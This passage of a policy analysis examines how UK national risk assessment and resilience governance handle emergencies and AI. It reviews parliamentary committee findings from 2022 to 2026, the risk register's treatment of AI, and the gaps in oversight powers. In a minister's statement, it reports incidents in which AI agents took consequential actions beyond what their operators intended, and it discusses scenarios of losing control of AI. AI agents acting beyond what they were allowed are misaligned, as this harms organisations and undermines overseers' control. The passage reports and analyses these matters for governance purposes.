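The government published its Resilience Framework in December 2022. In a House of Lords debate the following month, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the minister said that the government had chosen not to create a new body but was addressing "the spirit" of the committee's recommendations. Instead, it had appointed a head of resilience, created a resilience directorate in the Cabinet Office and revived the National Security Council's resilience subcommittee. It also promised a UK Resilience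 Academy to train people for emergencies, stronger local resilience forums in England and an annual statement to Parliament.

The minister pointed to the UK Resilience Forum as a source of outside challenge. A Cabinet minister was due to chair its next meeting. A forum that ministers run can bring in useful expertise, but it is a poor substitute for an independent inspector. In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament, a peer who welcomed much of the framework asked whether the government had considered a body like the Climate Change Committee.

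A speaker in evidence published by the UK Parliament made a similar criticism, using a new pathogen as the example. The speaker argued that someone outside the department that owned the risk should have sufficient powers to oversee its work, and that independent experts answerable to Parliament should scrutinise both the department and its overseer. The speaker noted that nobody had created the post of chief risk officer.

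The government went further on some points after Hallett reported. In its 2025 response it promised a national pandemic exercise, and that autumn it held Exercise Pegasus, the first on this scale since Cygnus. The National Security Council again has a resilience subcommittee, which comes close to the single ministerial committee she wanted. But the government has kept the lead department model and has not set up the statutory body. In a July 2026 speech carried by Westminster Brief, a peer on the government's side was still asking for an arm's-length organisation to mark "the Government's homework".

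The Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 is now the government's main programme for this work. In the Implementation Report of July 2026, the UK Government (2026) wrote that it had delivered a range of the plan's commitments and described its approach to risk assessment as "robust and agile". The report gives Parliament specific claims to question and partly meets the Joint Committee's 2020 request for annual reporting. However, the government is assessing its own work, so the report does not answer the complaint about independence.

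### Parliament's findings in 2026

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy returned to the question of responsibility in *The National Security Strategy*, published on 27 March 2026. Its members now included Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the House of Lords inquiry of 2021, and Lord Sedwill, who had been a witness in 2020. The committee found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of the government's 2025 security strategy. It also doubted that the Cabinet Office's oversight was strong enough, and wanted more detail about the new Resilience Academy's work and the protection of critical infrastructure.

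This finding concerns the commitments in a strategy and does not show that individual emergencies lack an owner. The government publishes a list of those owners in the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), which it last updated on 26 November 2026. The committee also asked how anyone would follow up on what the owners did. It recommended that the government assign each commitment to a named minister, have departments report at fixed points to the National Security Adviser, and send the committee annual updates.

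The committee had been unable to question the National Security Adviser in public, although it said this had been possible in every previous parliament. The government aims to spend 1.5% of GDP on security and resilience by 2035, but the committee could not establish clearly how the government would fund its commitments. The minister in charge of the Cabinet Office saw no need for a separate minister for homeland security because his department already coordinated the work.

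The House of Lords took the opposite view on a dedicated minister. According to a submission by the Hazards Forum, the House appointed its National Resilience Committee on 27 January 2026 with a deadline of 30 November. The committee reported two weeks early and found dozens of committees, plans and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected. According to the committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), fragmented leadership prevents national plans from being consistently put into practice.

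Ford (2026), in *Lords inquiry finds councils left out of emergency planning*, reported the Lords committee's finding that central government was holding back councils' efforts to prepare. The committee wanted local resilience forums to have legal status, clear duties and reliable funding, with regional centres to connect them to national decisions. It also recommended legally requiring companies and public services to run regular stress tests, and thought ministers should be less "squeamish" about telling the public what threats the country faces.

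The House of Lords committee recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service grade, and an annual statement to Parliament by the Prime Minister. The new officer seems much like the Chief Risk Officer of 2021 but would support a minister. The committee's main recommendations do not include an independent statutory inspector. A minister with no other duties would have less reason to neglect preparedness, but would still report on the government's own work.

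## What the criticism means for artificial intelligence and other new technology

None of the three bodies that criticised the NSRA set out to examine artificial intelligence (AI). The House of Lords committee came closest, hearing evidence on AI as a case study, along with biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. In 2021 it warned of a growing threat from the malicious use of technologies "which could be used for good or ill", and it quoted Cassidy Nelson's view that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon were "rapidly progressing". Both warnings concern deliberate misuse, whereas much of the British debate in 2026 is about the danger that people could lose control of an AI system.

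The committee also noted that the government did not plan to use the work of its new technology-insight function in the NSRA. Officials studying new technologies could therefore have spotted a danger without anyone adding it to the assessment.

Hallett's Module 1 report is about pandemics and other civil emergencies, not AI. None of her ten recommendations concerns AI, so applying her findings to it means drawing an analogy.

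In 2020 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy considered technology only as part of its work on biological risks. In December 2023 it published a report on ransomware, the software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays. The committee thought there was a high risk of a catastrophic attack for which the government's planning would prove inadequate. It found that the Home Office, the lead department, gave political priority to other issues, such as illegal migration. It wanted the Cabinet Office to take over, with the Deputy Prime Minister overseeing the work. The government refused in 2024 and left the Home Office in charge. Ransomware therefore had a clear lead department, but that department put other issues first, much as the health department did before Covid-19.

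### How official documents classify AI

The 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* listed AI among the chronic risks. The 2025 register also referred to AI "as a chronic risk", and the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it too, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question (Jarvis, 2026). The register does not give chronic risks a reasonable worst-case scenario or a place on the likelihood-impact matrix.

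Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, was asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Without saying that it would, he replied that these scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covered the full range of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. Officials had therefore considered loss of control, but in a different document from the one emergency planners use.

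The government added seven risks to the register in July 2026, including interference in the democratic process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also lists hacker attacks on the police, the water network and digital infrastructure, and a widespread IT outage, among the additions. Defence Online (2026) described the update as a response to a world in which AI is "accelerating both the sophistication and proliferation of cyber attacks". The two outlets present AI as making a familiar kind of attack worse, and none of the new scenarios they name involves an AI system acting outside human control.

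The chronic label suits some effects of AI, such as a gradual loss of jobs or of trust in what people see online, but a sudden failure would be an acute risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a set of measures announced on 12 October, includes a warning that a major incident involving AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision) could develop faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

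### Testing this treatment against the earlier criticisms

No critic has examined whether the objections to the NSRA's method apply to the official treatment of AI. Most of them seem to apply more strongly to AI than to floods or pandemics, but this is an inference.

Officials estimated the likelihood of an influenza pandemic from three events in a century, but there is no comparable record for a catastrophe caused by AI. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, reported continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If one group of experts put the chance of some AI disaster within five years at 0.1% and another put it at 10%, their estimates would score 1 and 4 out of 5 on the 2026 scale, and officials would have to choose a score from that range.

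Ortwin Renn's system has a class for this situation, named Pythia after the oracle at Delphi. It contains risks for which both the likelihood and the size of the damage are very uncertain. Renn recommended precaution for them because there is too little information to rank them by expected harm.

AI also has a high velocity. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, reported that the length of cyber task the most advanced models could reliably complete in tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length grows about five times in a year and 28 times in two years. The chance of a successful attack will not rise in proportion, because defenders can use the same models, but an assessment of AI-enabled attacks could still be badly out of date after a year.

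There are signs that cyber attacks are changing rapidly. The Prime Minister told senior MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript of the evidence, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Some of the increase may come from victims being quicker to suspect AI and report it.

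The rules on time horizons fit AI poorly. An AI system that escaped control without anyone intending it would count as a hazard rather than a malicious threat. Officials would therefore assess the risk over five years instead of two, even though it is one of the fastest-changing.

The objection about single scenarios has already had some effect. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, sets out five futures for policymakers to plan with. They range from a "slow burn" to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, and are meant to be a shared baseline for long-term planning across government. A ministry can use them to check whether a policy would still work in 2030, but they cannot replace an emergency scenario, because emergency planners need to know how many hospitals would lose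 which services and for how long.

Finally, AI could affect many sectors at once. If hospitals, banks and councils all rely on the same model, a fault in it could affect them all on the same day. Departments that each assess only their own sector would miss this risk. The new register entry for a mass IT failure is a useful precedent, because one faulty product can cause that too.

### Which ministry leads on AI

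At the start of 2026, the science ministry kept the AI risk register and answered Parliament's questions about AI. In March, Narayan, a junior minister there, responded to a question about whether the government's models of the risks from frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) were adequate. His answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests such systems and works with their developers.

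The government then reorganised its ministries. By September Kanishka Narayan was Minister for Artificial Intelligence and attended Cabinet. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of its science committee, is addressed to him at both the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Although his job spans two departments, the Cabinet Office appears to lead on AI risk, because his September statement came from there and it was the lead publisher of the October measures. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

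This is close to what Hallett recommended for whole-system civil emergencies, with the Cabinet Office in charge and a senior committee above it. The Joint Committee also wanted this for ransomware but did not get it. A minister responsible only for AI is less likely to neglect it than a Home Secretary who also handles policing and immigration.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the Cabinet Office also coordinates the NSRA, so the ministry that leads on AI would also run the process for scoring AI risks. For most other risks, the Cabinet Office can at least press a separate department to do better. Responsibility for regulating AI is more scattered. The Joint Committee on Human Rights examined harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found that many regulators deal with some of these harms but that no single body coordinates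 the work.

### What the government did in 2026

Narayan told Parliament on 7 September that over the summer AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported.

He said that existing best practice in security, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented these incidents, yet the organisations affected had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. If he is right on both points, meeting the standards is not enough. This supports the House of Lords committee's request for a measure of vulnerability. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely the next incident is, but inspectors could check how many organisations follow best practice.

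The statement included several sums of money:

- £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents
- £210 million for the cyber security of public services
- £90 million over three years for resilience in the wider economy

Only the first sum is specifically for AI. Narayan also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had published advice in August on using AI agents securely.

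The measures of 12 October were mostly promises to examine possible changes. The exception was the Cabinet Office's decision to extend two trials that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems. It also said it would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a proposed law on the defences of essential services such as hospitals and utilities, to cover the risk of losing control of AI. It would also look at how people should report serious incidents and near misses, and how the government should respond to an incident involving AI agents.

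Reporting near misses would be an improvement on the secrecy that surrounded Exercise Cygnus. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, published the results of its investigation into its own incident within months. But the institute was investigating itself, and private companies hold much of the other evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and science, complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Declassifying more of the NSRA would not reveal information that companies have not given the government.

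The government went further at the end of November, after the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister that it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The same week, the Prime Minister was dealing with a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Investigators had not finished, but he thought the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools,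 hospitals and councils.

### The gaps a Commons committee found

In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government "has still not decided how or when it will act". He was speaking after hearing from the officials, AI companies and former employees of AI companies on 13 October. Three weeks earlier, Narayan (2026) had written to him that the full range of possible interventions was still under consideration.

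The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. Three of them relate directly to the older criticism of national risk assessment.

The government has not defined which harms from AI are unacceptable or how much risk is too much. The NSRA does not set these limits either, because its scores only compare risks with one another. The committee said that ministers should set the limits and answer to Parliament for them. Limits would also give safety tests a practical use, because no agreed rule currently determines what happens if the AI Security Institute finds that a model can help someone to make a weapon.

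The institute also has no legal right to examine a model before its release. It relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which the committee valued but thought could fail when it was most needed, if a company and the institute disagreed about whether a model was safe. The government also lacks adequate powers to restrict or stop the use of a dangerous system. This problem goes further than the earlier complaint that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat could not command departments, because the Cabinet could have ordered a department to act on Exercise Cygnus, but ministers have no such authority over an AI company.

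Burnham's evidence on 30 November is the nearest thing to a government reply so far, since a formal response is not normally due for two months. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
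- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Byrne told him that the four principles echoed many of the committee's own, which is fair about incident reporting and independent checks. But the four principles do not set a level of acceptable risk or, by themselves, give British ministers the power to halt anything. The government has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing. In October Narayan told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but a company could still decide for itself that its controls were adequate.

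### Whether a national risk register suits AI

There is a good case that a register of civil emergencies is the wrong tool for AI. Its purpose, as Jarvis put it, is "to inform emergency preparedness and resilience activity". A council planner in Leeds can prepare for a flood but cannot control how a company in California trains a model. The most useful measures are tests before release, legal thresholds and a power to stop, which all belong in regulation. An entry for AI might even do harm if it led ministers to believe the risk was under control, which is the false confidence that the House of Lords committee warned about.

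This is a strong argument against a single entry called "artificial intelligence", which would be as unhelpful as one called "electricity", but a much weaker one against a few specific scenarios. The government is already paying for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and somebody has to decide how large an incident it should be able to handle. Hospitals and water companies need to know how long they might have to work without computer systems they no longer trust. Reasonable worst-case scenarios are meant for answering these questions. A red team could then ask which other scenarios officials had dismissed too quickly.

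One reply is that planners do not need an AI scenario if they already prepare for the consequences that many disasters share. The House of Lords committee considered "generalised resilience" the right response to increasingly unpredictable risks, and for many AI incidents it probably is. Paper records help a hospital whether a person or an AI agent disabled its network. They would also help in an attack that nobody had imagined and that no list of scenarios would therefore include.

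But this approach works only if there is something left to recover and the cause goes away. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can download and run it. They cannot recall the copies afterwards. If such a model proved good at helping people design pathogens, the health service could prepare for each outbreak, but people could still use the model to cause more. Only a decision before release could prevent that, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible release as one of the ten gaps it identified.

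The UK has limited power over such decisions because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. British law could restrict what those companies offer in the UK, but it could not stop a developer abroad from publishing a model's weights. Preparing for the consequences is therefore more important for the UK than for a country that could control development. The UK's limited control is also a reason for the Prime Minister to seek an international agreement, because no single lead department could manage prevention on this scale.
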